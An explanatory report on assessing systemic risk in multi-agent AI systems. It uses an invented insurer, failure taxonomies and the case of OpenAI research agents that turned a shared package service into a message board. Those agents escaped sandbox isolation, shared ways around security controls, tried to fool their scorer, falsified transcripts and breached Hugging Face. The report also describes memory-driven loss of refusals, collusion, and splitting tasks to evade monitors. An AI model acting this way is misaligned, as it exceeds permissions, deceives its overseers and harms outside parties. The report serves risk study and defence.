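# Systemic risk assessment for multi-agent AI systems with growing capabilities

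## What a multi-agent system is and what a risk assessment of one has to establish

A multi-agent AI system is a group of two or more AI agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Companies set up such groups to handle insurance claims, write software or answer customers. Other groups form without a plan, when agents from different departments start reading and editing the same documents. Assessors of systemic risk try to find out how the group as a whole could cause harm, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the people responsible can accept that risk. Their procedure comes from general risk management, and the idea of systemic risk comes from the study of financial crises. The work is difficult because agents that each pass their own tests can still do damage together, and because the group keeps changing after the assessment as its agents gain new tools,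 connections and abilities.

### Agents, tools and connections

An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Developers train the model on very large amounts of writing, and on its own it responds to an input with text and then stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the surrounding software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness repeatedly turns the model's output into an action and the result into the model's next input. It may also include checkpoints where a person has to approve an action first. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, a memory and other services.

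The loop distinguishes an agent from a workflow, which is a fixed chain of steps, some of which call a language model. Developers can list every step of a workflow before it runs, such as summarising an email, sorting it and then filing it. They cannot do this for an agent because its next step depends on the result of the last one.

A tool is any function or service an agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a database search, a web browser or a payment service. An agent's tools determine what its mistakes can affect. If a model with a payment tool gets a sum wrong, it can pay the wrong amount rather than just write a wrong sentence in a chat window. A capability is something an agent, or a group of agents acting together, can bring about. It depends on both the tools and the skill of the model using them, so a better model can add capabilities to an agent even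 if its tools stay the same.

A connection is any channel, planned or not, through which one agent affects another. Reid and colleagues count structured calls between programs, messages in ordinary language, and files that several agents read and write. Shared files are the easiest to miss because no agent sends anything to another. One agent might leave a note on Monday, and another might read it on Thursday and act differently. A company that runs ten copies of the same agent design has ten agents, each with its own inputs and history, and a connection between any two of them is enough to make a multi-agent system.

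In mid-2026, the same researchers consulted a selection of insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and agent start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding tools. Where firms did chain agents together, often only one was active at a time, and it passed the whole original request to the next, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Looser contact between agents, through shared documents, calendars and code, was already possible in ordinary offices.

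### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer runs three agents on the same language model. The intake agent reads customers' emails and works out what each customer wants. The records agent searches private claim files for facts relevant to the request. The payments agent issues credits of up to £50 for things like a late repair or a double charge. The intake agent passes requests to the records agent, which passes its findings to the payments agent, and nothing else connects them. The insurer owns all three agents and can inspect or switch off any of them, so this is an easier case than one where the agents belong to different organisations.

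The insurer's staff test each agent before launch. The intake agent sorts a few hundred old emails correctly, the records agent passes claim details only to the payments agent, and the payments agent refuses every credit above its limit. The staff then sign off the assessment.

Three things change over the following months. The intake agent gets a tool for sending email so it can ask customers for missing claim numbers. All three agents get a shared notes folder because they had been losing track of cases that ran over several days. Then the supplier replaces the language model with a stronger version. Each change is sensible and looks minor to the person who approves it.

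### Risk, and the stages of assessing it

The risk of a harm combines its likelihood with its severity, as in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for AI. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guideline better known as ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. But in practice, risk managers who follow it also work with events, their consequences and their likelihood.

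Some invented figures for the insurer show why both likelihood and severity matter. Suppose the payments agent issues 200 credits a day, gets one in a hundred wrong, and loses £20 each time. That costs £40 a day, or about £14,600 a year. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-200 chance each year that the whole archive of claim files leaks, at a cost of £6 million. The expected loss from a leak is £30,000 a year, about twice as much, although staff may work there for decades without seeing one. These averages don't show that the insurer can absorb the wrong credits every year but might not survive the leak. A good assessment therefore keeps likelihood and severity separate for as long as possible and doesn't report only their product.

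ISO 31000 divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) pose a question for each stage.

| Stage | Question | What comes out | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | "What could happen?" | A set of failure modes | The records agent opens the wrong file, so the payments agent credits the wrong customer |
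| Analysis | "What can be measured about the impact and likelihood?" | Measurements, and the methods behind them | How often the wrong file comes back in 1,000 trial requests, and how much money leaves each time |
| Evaluation | "Is this risk acceptable or does it need treatment?" | A ranking of the risks and a decision on each | Accept the loss, or have a clerk approve every credit |

A failure mode is a specific way the system can fail. It becomes a risk once somebody assigns it a likelihood and a severity, so an assessor who misses a failure mode at the start will never measure it. The word "evaluation" can be confusing here because AI developers use it for testing what a model can do, which belongs to analysis in ISO's scheme.

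Before these steps, ISO has the organisation define the scope of the exercise and the criteria for judging risks. Treatment and monitoring come afterwards. The document is advisory, and ISO offers no certification against it. ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2023 and has marked it for revision.

### Systemic risk, from banks to agents

After the financial crisis that began in August 2007, the G20 governments asked how national authorities could identify the institutions, markets and instruments that mattered to the whole financial system. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part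 of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. Under this definition, a crash in share prices is not systemic, however many people it makes poorer, unless it also disrupts a financial service.

The definition rests on the argument that a bank manages its own risks against its own returns and has little reason to count the losses its failure would impose on others. The system can therefore be fragile even when a regulator finds every bank in reasonable order. The IMF, BIS and FSB proposed three criteria for identifying the most important parts of the system: size, substitutability (whether anyone else could provide the same service after a failure) and interconnectedness. They added that institutions too small to matter individually can matter as a cluster if they fall into distress at the same time.

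These criteria apply fairly easily to the insurer. Every request goes through the intake agent, if the records agent stops, no other agent can open a claim file, and a bad summary at the start reaches the payments agent two steps later. The remark about clusters applies best, because the three agents run on the same model.

That shared dependence is the centre of the theory that two Federal Reserve researchers, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, build for AI agents. They start with a single agent and adapt the formula banks use for expected credit losses, which multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults, the loss if that happens, and the amount exposed. For an agent this becomes:

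expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can reach. The formula is adequate for one agent but not for many agents that run on the same model. Suppose each of the insurer's three agents fails on one request in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail on the same request one time in a million. If every failure comes from one flaw in the shared model, all three fail together one time in a hundred, and adding more agents of the same kind would not lower that rate. This is a correlated failure, in which many agents fail at once because they share a model, a prompt, data or a service. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general result of this kind for the average loss in the worst cases. Under their assumptions, the shared model keeps that loss above a minimum, however many agents are added. Their parameters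 are illustrative and they leave calibration to real deployments as an open problem, so an assessor can use their result to decide where to look, but not as a source of figures.

Other researchers define systemic risk without tying it to finance. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply the term to any combination of people and technology that produces some result. They call a risk systemic if it could significantly impair that combination or a large part of it, or seriously damage social values, assets or goods. They focus on emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce from the components one by one. They also stress that such risks depend on the domain. A coordinated virus attack might black out a power network almost at once, while an attack on a gas network would still leave gas in the pipes.

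For a group of agents, it is enough to define systemic risk as the risk of harm to a whole system, or a large part of it, arising from how its parts interact. This is narrower than the term's legal sense in the EU's AI Act, which Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, interpret as large-scale harm to society from general-purpose models. The narrower definition doesn't specify what "the system" is, so assessors must decide. At the insurer, it could be the three agents, the claims department, or the firm with all its customers. A failure that wrecks the group of agents may barely affect the firm and its customers as a whole.

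### How sound agents produce a bad result

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with three agents. A forecasting agent detects a TikTok craze for retro games consoles, predicts a 300% surge in demand, and sends the forecast to a stock agent and a pricing agent at the same time. The stock agent orders consoles in bulk, which makes sense at the current price, but the pricing agent raises the price by 250%, a reasonable move if customers are desperate to buy. The new price wipes out demand just as the shipments arrive, leaving the retailer with warehouses full of unwanted consoles.

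Each of these agents could pass a test on its own, but as the authors write, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The forecast was reasonable, and so was each agent's response to it. However, the stock agent's order depended on a price that the pricing agent was about to change, and a test of the stock agent alone does not include the pricing agent. A better forecast would not have helped, since both agents would have received it and reacted in the same way.

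Interaction can also make a system safer. For example, several agents that vote on an answer can correct one agent's mistake. Voting helps less when the agents' errors are correlated, as they often are when the agents run on the same model.

### Ways for a group of agents to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate, and at least one of them could have done better without any of the others doing worse. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers' pricing programs keep prices high. The same three classes now appear in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks.

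Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on miscoordination between driving agents. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A second model described each road scene to them. The agents failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it, although each was following its own country's rule. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a weak model. When two conventions are both correct but incompatible, and the agents have no time to talk, following the rules causes the failure.

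The authors expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because that harm comes from agents pursuing their goals successfully. So nobody can assume that a stronger model from the insurer's supplier makes the system safer.

Their three classes leave something out, as they say themselves. An agent that is merely incompetent, or easy to attack, can do harm whatever its goals are. They deal with this through a separate list of seven risk factors, conditions that make failures more likely:

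- information asymmetries, where one agent has information that another lacks
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections greatly alters the behaviour of the group
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours bad behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other
- difficulties with commitment and trust
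- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or capabilities that none of its members has
- security weaknesses specific to groups of agents

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues starts from the other end. Its authors work at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and they look at agents inside a single organisation, where most failures come from unreliability and few from clever pursuit of the wrong goal. They describe six failure modes:

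- Cascading reliability failures: one agent makes an error, and the agents after it accept the error as sound and build on it.
- Inter-agent communication failures: a message loses or changes its meaning on the way from one agent to another.
- Monoculture collapse: agents with the same or similar models inside fail on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias: agents back up each other's mistakes when they should be checking them.
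- Deficient theory of mind: an agent acts on wrong assumptions about another agent's information, goals or behaviour.
- Mixed motive dynamics: each agent does well by its own target, and the organisation does badly.

In the paper's mapping, only the first of these is a concern for an agent working alone, because the agent itself may be unreliable. In a group it becomes a cascade, a failure that passes from one agent to others along their connections. Monoculture collapse is a kind of correlated failure and can happen without any connection between the agents. It is easy to mistake for conformity bias, since in both cases all the agents agree on a wrong answer. One way to tell them apart is to ask each agent without showing it the others' answers. If they still make the same mistake, the likely cause is something they have in common, and if the mistake disappears, they were copying each other.

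The two classifications group failures differently. In Gradient's, the retailer's unsold consoles come under deficient theory of mind. In Hammond's, the same episode is miscoordination if the stock and pricing agents both serve the retailer's total profit, and conflict if each has its own target. This difference hardly matters to an assessor, because the lists are most useful at the identification stage, as prompts for failures nobody has thought of yet. Neither Gradient nor Hammond presents their list as complete.

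### A scope that keeps changing

A conventional risk assessment starts with a written scope of the activity. On the first day, the insurer's scope was easy to write: the system would read emails, look up claim files and issue credits of up to £50, with one connection from intake to records and one from records to payments. But even then, a list of intended activities gave little indication of the unintended ones, because a language model can attempt tasks in almost any domain.

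Each change affects the list differently. The email tool adds one line. The shared folder also adds one line, but it lets every agent leave something for every other agent. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way connections, so the folder takes the insurer's three agents from two connections to all six. The new model adds no lines, but it may change how the agents perform every activity already listed. For this reason, Reid and colleagues advise re-testing any agent after a software update, and here one update affects all three agents at once.

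The worst result comes from combining the changes. The records agent writes claim details into the folder, and the intake agent, which can now email anyone, reads the folder. The system can therefore send private claim files to strangers, though nobody approved this and no single tool does it. The staff's earlier test, in which the records agent gave claim details only to the payments agent, was accurate at the time but no longer describes the system.

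ISO 31000 does account for change. Its British edition, BSI's *Risk management* (2018), includes the principle that risks can emerge, change or disappear as an organisation's circumstances change, and it emphasises that the process is iterative. The financial authorities also warned in 2009 that any judgement of systemic importance would vary over time. But ISO 31000 is a sixteen-page guideline for every kind of organisation, so it cannot specify which changes to a group of agents invalidate which findings, and the insurer needs to know this.

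An assessment of a multi-agent system therefore has to include a dated record of the agents, tools, connections and model version that the findings apply to, and an account of what these can cause in combination, as well as a list of risks with a likelihood and a severity for each. It also has to set reassessment triggers, which are changes or observations, specified in advance, after which the existing assessment is no longer valid. If the insurer had made "any agent gains a way to send data outside the firm" a trigger, the request for an email tool would have gone back to the assessors before the intake agent sent its first message.

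## How tools, connections and capabilities grow after an assessment

The insurer's staff approved all three changes, so someone could have kept a list of them. Other kinds of growth happen without approval. An agent may install a program halfway through a task, learn the wrong lesson from last month's cases, or find that a second agent reads the same files. Each kind of growth invalidates a different assumption behind the assessment, and assessors who know which assumption no longer holds also know which findings to redo.

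| Route of growth | Assumption it breaks | How it could happen at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff add a tool, or an agent picks one while running | The list of tools is complete, and each tool still does what it did at approval | The intake agent installs a free program for reading scanned letters |
| Agents connect through a shared service | Agents affect each other only along planned connections | The intake agent reads claim details that the records agent left in the notes folder |
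| The supplier changes the model | Test results for the old model describe the new one | The new model acts on notes that the old one ignored |
| An agent builds up memory | The agent behaves next month as it did in its first test | The payments agent has stored many cases in which a credit earned a good rating |
| Agents create other agents | The assessor knows how many agents there are | The records agent starts five helpers to search old files, each with its own access |
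| A group pools its abilities | The group can do no more than its ablest member | One agent can open claim files and another can send email |
| Further training alters dispositions | An agent's habits stay the same while its skills improve | The insurer trains the agents on quickly closed claims, and they learn to skip checks |

A disposition is what an agent tends to do when it gets the chance, not what it is able to do. Several routes can be open at once, as when agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

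### Tools and models that change after approval

A list of approved tools goes out of date fastest when agents write or fetch their own. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and an agent could write a small tool for it, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second carried a hidden risk, such as an archive that an attacker had prepared. Averaged over eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a check that the new situation needed.

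The same researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the projects. An instruction to judge each project's safety beforehand raised that rate to 69%.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. In 13 of the replications, that cause was a tool or package that was malicious from the start or had changed after approval. Five models in use in 2026 did harm in 49% to 73% of those runs, a higher rate than for any other cause, and in none of the controls. An assessor who records only a tool's name would miss a change made after approval. A fingerprint of the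 tool's contents would reveal the change, but not whether the new version is safe.

A new model from the supplier can change how agents treat each other. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan et al., 2026) compared two successive versions of the GLM model in a setting where an agent could see that others were using the same service. The share of runs in which the agent reasoned about the others rose from 2% with GLM 5.2 to 92% with GLM 5.3, which often then shared a way around the security controls with them. Upgrading could therefore create active connections between a firm's agents even if the firm added no new channels.

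A new model can also be safer. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of their replications, and it caused harm in 12% of the incident runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. It avoided five mistakes that at least four of those models had made. Nobody can tell in advance whether a new model will be safer or less safe, but checking it against known failures by running the replications costs only $0.54 to $47. This check can't find failures that nobody has reported yet.

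### Memory, new agents and further training

An agent's memory can invalidate a safety finding even if its model and tools don't change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of programming problems three times and store the strategies it learned. With those strategies in view, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before. The strategies came from ordinary programming work, and no attacker was involved. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to only 66.9%.

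In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Judging from the logs, the likely cause was an unreasonable refund that the agent granted between rounds 50 and 60. It received a high rating and afterwards treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. The insurer's payments agent could easily learn the same habit. The experiment used one model in one invented setting, with ten questions per test, so the timing can't be generalized to other agents. But a single case can be enough to make a stable agent suddenly unsafe, and a quarterly review could come months too late.

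Further training had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps on tasks the models had generated themselves, and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined little by little, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Regular tests are more likely to catch a gradual decline like this than a sudden one.

If agents can create other agents, the agent count that the rest of the assessment depends on is no longer reliable. OpenAI trains its leading models to start a few sub-agents and divide work among them when they have a tool for doing so. If each of the insurer's three agents started two helpers, there would be nine agents, and the number of possible one-way connections would rise from six to 72. Software that optimises a system can also add parts to it. Shao and colleagues used such software to improve a one-step coding system over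 20 rounds, and the final system made three separate attempts at each answer, then chose among them. The model stayed the same and the new design looked harmless, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This was partly because the selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could be the most dangerous one.

### A message board between isolated agents

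The OpenAI case began with an internal software package service that AI agents shared. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behavior that earned a reward. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended most of the agents to have no contact with each other, and many had no internet access. But they could install software from the package service, and many used the same login for it.

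OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the first message appeared on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and others going online without permission.

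According to the company's longer technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents that were using the package service as a message board during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The OpenAI staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took the service down. Staff opened a security incident the next day, removed the shared login from new work, and had a rebuilt service running on 6 July. The rebuild erased the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

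By 8 July, agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best independent counts. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

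Agents mostly used the board to discuss difficult tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. Each was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

The investigators disagree about what the agents wanted. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's forensic team thought the agents were trying to steal solutions, while METR found that most joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI reports that most agents already had the right answer but believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they had got it. So an assessor could not have relied on the agents to stop once they had the answer they needed to pass.

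OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) objects that none of these is unusual. Even if the three conditions rarely occur together in one run, a company that launches tens of thousands of agents on the same tasks should expect them to do so in some runs, and one message board was enough to draw in the other agents.

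### What an assessor would have had to know

Simple facts, most of them available early, were enough to cast doubt on the isolation without anyone having to predict a break-in at Hugging Face.

| What an assessor needed to know | Earliest date | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate sandboxes share a package service, and often a login | Before the first run | The design of the test environment |
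| Agents write files to the service as well as fetching packages from it | 20 April | The service's records |
| Agents use those files to contact each other | 12 May | The service's records, then an internal team in late May and the responders on 27 June |
| Many of the test's tasks may be impossible | Before the July tests | Earlier test results |
| The model under test had trained while the first board existed | Before testing resumed on 7 July | The dates of the training runs |

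The first fact alone was enough to reject the claim that the agents could not affect each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents built the original board with the login they had been given, without exploiting any flaw. The connection had existed from the start, but agents only began to use it in May.

By 27 June, two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the board, but the people who decided to resume testing in July lacked that information. In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. This helps explain why, in July, staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and restored the service. Those repairs were right for a faulty server, but the model had changed as well. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate,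 and erasing the messages did not change that habit.

In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level while serious cases, such as passing on data that the other agents should not have had, rose sharply. A simple count of rule-breaking would not have revealed the problem either, which is another reason to assess likelihood and severity separately.

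To test whether ordinary safety testing would have predicted the behaviour, Slocum and colleagues divided the incident into four steps: writing to shared infrastructure, asking other agents for help, sharing methods of attack, and using those methods on outside systems. They built a small imitation of each step and ran several public models 64 times on each. Asking for help was the hardest to reproduce, but models did it much more often when the researchers added a line saying they had been trained to collaborate. The researchers acknowledge that these hand-built tests succeeded only because they knew what to look for. An automated tester given only a general description of each behaviour eventually produced all four, but it used most of its computing on getting models to ask for help.

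Wang and colleagues had less trouble getting agents to ask for help. They ran 70 agents on separate machines, and half of them could not complete the task because their decryption keys had supposedly been sent to other agents by mistake. One line of the configuration mentioned a message board. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request there, the first about a minute after the run began. When the same line mentioned a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. The results of the two studies probably differ because Slocum's agents had to infer from stray files that other agents were present, whereas Wang's could read the board's address.

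In a larger run, the instructions forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. This doesn't show that the rule made things worse, because that run also included a sentence about scoring that the first one lacked. Wang and colleagues advise keeping shared services out of such sandboxes. Their experiment did not reproduce the whole incident, since no agent obtained a key and an offline copy could not include the escape.

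### What a group adds

The board also kept information after the agent that wrote it had stopped running, so it worked as a shared memory. The agent that started the main board passed its research to a newer agent, which went on to assign work to hundreds of others. OpenAI had not set up this hierarchy. METR's team sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had taken on work that led back to this coordinator.

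METR's investigators believe that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but gave the others useful information, whereas a lone agent has no other agents to pass results to. The investigators are less sure how much the coordination helped overall. The agents sometimes got in each other's way, and they were looking for a general way to fool the scorer but had not found one by 13 July. In Anthropic's experiments, a coordinated group found about as many software flaws as independent agents did for the same amount of generated text, which also gives some reason to doubt how much coordination helps.

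### Anderson's reading, and the doubts about it

Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws broader lessons from the case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). He also uses evidence from a UK government test in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories, and from a hacking group that used Claude for espionage. He argues that combining safe agents often doesn't produce a safe system, that many copies of a model can become misaligned at once, and that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals.

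A property composes if a group has it whenever every member does. Being unable to do something doesn't always compose. No agent at the insurer can leak the claim files alone, but two of them can together. Similarly, in the espionage case, the hackers had Claude divide the operation into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate sub-agents. Anthropic's monitoring checked the pieces individually and missed the overall operation.

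Anderson's more contentious claim is that membership of the group made OpenAI's agents behave worse. Their written reasoning provides some direct evidence. One agent justified carrying on partly because its peers were doing so. Another had stopped over an unauthorised action and resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO", as if that were permission. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may only have given them an excuse. Experiments by Slocum and colleagues strengthen this doubt, because GLM 5.2 tried to misuse the package service in all 64 runs of an impossible spreadsheet task with no other agents to follow. The group may still have made the misbehaviour worse, but no published experiment separates its influence from the agents' own tendency to cheat.

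The argument about correlation is better supported, within limits. Anderson is concerned about misalignment that depends on context, where an agent that behaves well in most situations misbehaves in a particular one, and other copies of the same model do the same in that situation. The misbehavior can spread from agent to agent, or every copy can encounter the same feature of a shared environment. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began and found that over 90% soon joined in. But those agents had already found the board and stayed, and most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used it. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board. The failure was common among agents with the same problem and rare among the rest. An average failure rate over all tasks would therefore mislead an assessor, because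 the agents most likely to fail are also likely to fail together.

Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the risk of ideas spreading from one agent to another is easy to reduce at present. He suspects they found this partly because it is hard to invent messages as persuasive as those that would emerge in a real group. He may be right, but nobody has run an experiment to test this.

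Anderson's case that agents' goals will become more ambitious has the least evidence behind it. He expects agents with larger aims to recruit more because they need more help, and ambitious goals to spread within a group for the same reason. He also expects efforts to shut groups down to leave the most persistent ones running. The return of the board after OpenAI erased it fits this last prediction. The rest of the incident fits less well, because the agents were still trying to pass a test even as their methods became extreme, and Anderson calls the evidence mixed. His argument gives assessors a reason to check whether a group's goals are changing, but no basis for estimating how likely that is.

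He also warns against training agents simply to distrust one another. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it began to lie and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to some business-specific training, and a later model trained without either did not show it. A fix for collusion can therefore produce conflict, so an assessor has to treat the fix as another change to the system.

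The July figures are a poor estimate of what customers' agents would do, but better evidence about internal testing, where a developer may switch safeguards off on purpose. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it ran them without the classifiers that normally block such work. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running during these tests either. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The company also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it had improved them with knowledge of the incident.

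Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check the whole account. METR's team spent six days on site and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which left out the training that may have produced the behaviour. They could not run the main model. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were too long to read in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and expect that they missed others. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

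Some claims had to change as more information came out. Anderson wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. He still seems to be right about reporting. Axios reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that investigators found a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI but none that did. But OpenAI's account, published the same day as his article, describes agents that refused to take part and a few that acted to stop the transfer of private data. In late September, the company was still reviewing its models' past activity and had notified dozens of other organisations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

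## Scenario analysis and hazard analysis

The insurer's staff approved every change that made the leak of claim files possible, but nobody was assigned to look for the leak. Scenario analysis and hazard analysis are two ways to look for such failures. In scenario analysis, assessors pick a change and trace how the agents would respond, up to the point where someone is harmed. In hazard analysis, they start from the harm and search the system methodically for ways it could happen. Both methods belong to the identification stage, so they produce failure modes, whose likelihoods have to be estimated by other methods.

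### Writing a scenario

The insurer's staff could have written a scenario in six steps on the day the intake agent got its email tool.

1. **Fix the boundary.** The staff decide who is in the story. They include the three agents, the claims department and the customers, some of whom have AI assistants that write complaints for them.
2. **List the agents and their incentives.** An agent's incentive is whatever its instructions, training or ratings reward. The intake agent does well when few requests are incomplete, the records agent when it finds files quickly, and the payments agent when customers rate it highly. The customers' assistants do well when they get money.
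3. **Choose a change.** The intake agent can now send email.
4. **Follow the interaction to a harm.** Before the change, a vague complaint about a late repair went nowhere. Now the intake agent replies with a list of the missing details. A customer's assistant fills them in, whether or not the repair was late. The records agent finds nothing in the file to contradict the story, and the payments agent issues £50. The assistant stores the wording that worked and uses it again for other customers.
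5. **Note the early signs.** Complaints start to resemble each other, and more credits fall exactly on the limit.
6. **Extract a general risk.** Agents that tell outsiders what a successful request looks like make false requests easier to write.

Scenarios usually go wrong in the fourth step, because the writer can make any event come next. It helps to ask, for each event, which agent acts, what information it has by then, and why it would act that way. The last step matters because analysts can check other systems for the general risk, while the details of the scenario would be useless there. Staff who wrote this scenario would have a good account of fraud but would still have missed the leak.

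### The Fraunhofer scenarios

In a December 2025 study, Darius and colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, developed two much longer scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. They also invented a notation for the scenarios, called Agentology, which has two kinds of diagram.

A structure diagram shows who is in the system and how they affect each other. It uses separate symbols for software that always behaves the same way, agents whose behaviour is probabilistic, and people. Different types of line show whether participants pass on information or a task, communicate, or coordinate by changing their surroundings. The last type would suit the insurer's notes folder, where no agent addresses another directly.

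A process diagram shows what happens over time. Solid arrows connect each stage to the next, and dashed arrows mark feedback, where a later stage changes an earlier one. Individual actions are at the bottom, and the behaviour of the whole system is above them. An upward arrow marks each place where several actions jointly produce something new.

To sort what emerges, the researchers use a 2005 classification by Jochen Fromm, which depends mainly on feedback:

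- **Type I** has no feedback from the whole to its parts. A mechanical clock is an example.
- **Type II** has such feedback. In the stable form (IIa), some of it dampens change. In the unstable form (IIb), it all pushes in the same direction, as in a nuclear chain reaction.
- **Type III** has many feedback loops, which may work against each other. Its second form (IIIb) covers systems that reorganise after a shock.
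- **Type IV** is the appearance of entirely new kinds of system, such as life or culture.

The researchers set aside types I and IV as irrelevant to today's interacting agents. Knowing the type helps an assessor anticipate what form the trouble may take, such as a runaway price or a series of bubbles, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody can predict the effect itself from the structure alone. The classification is still useful as a warning about changes. For example, the insurer's requests originally flowed one way, from intake to records to payments, but the notes folder lets the payments agent influence the intake agent, which makes feedback possible.

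The two scenarios contain five patterns.

| Pattern | How it develops | Fromm's type |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Trading agents buy electricity after a hopeful forecast, others copy the price rise, and news of the rise attracts more buyers | IIb |
| Tacit collusion | One firm's pricing agent tries a higher price, a rival's agent matches it, and both learn that high prices pay | IIb |
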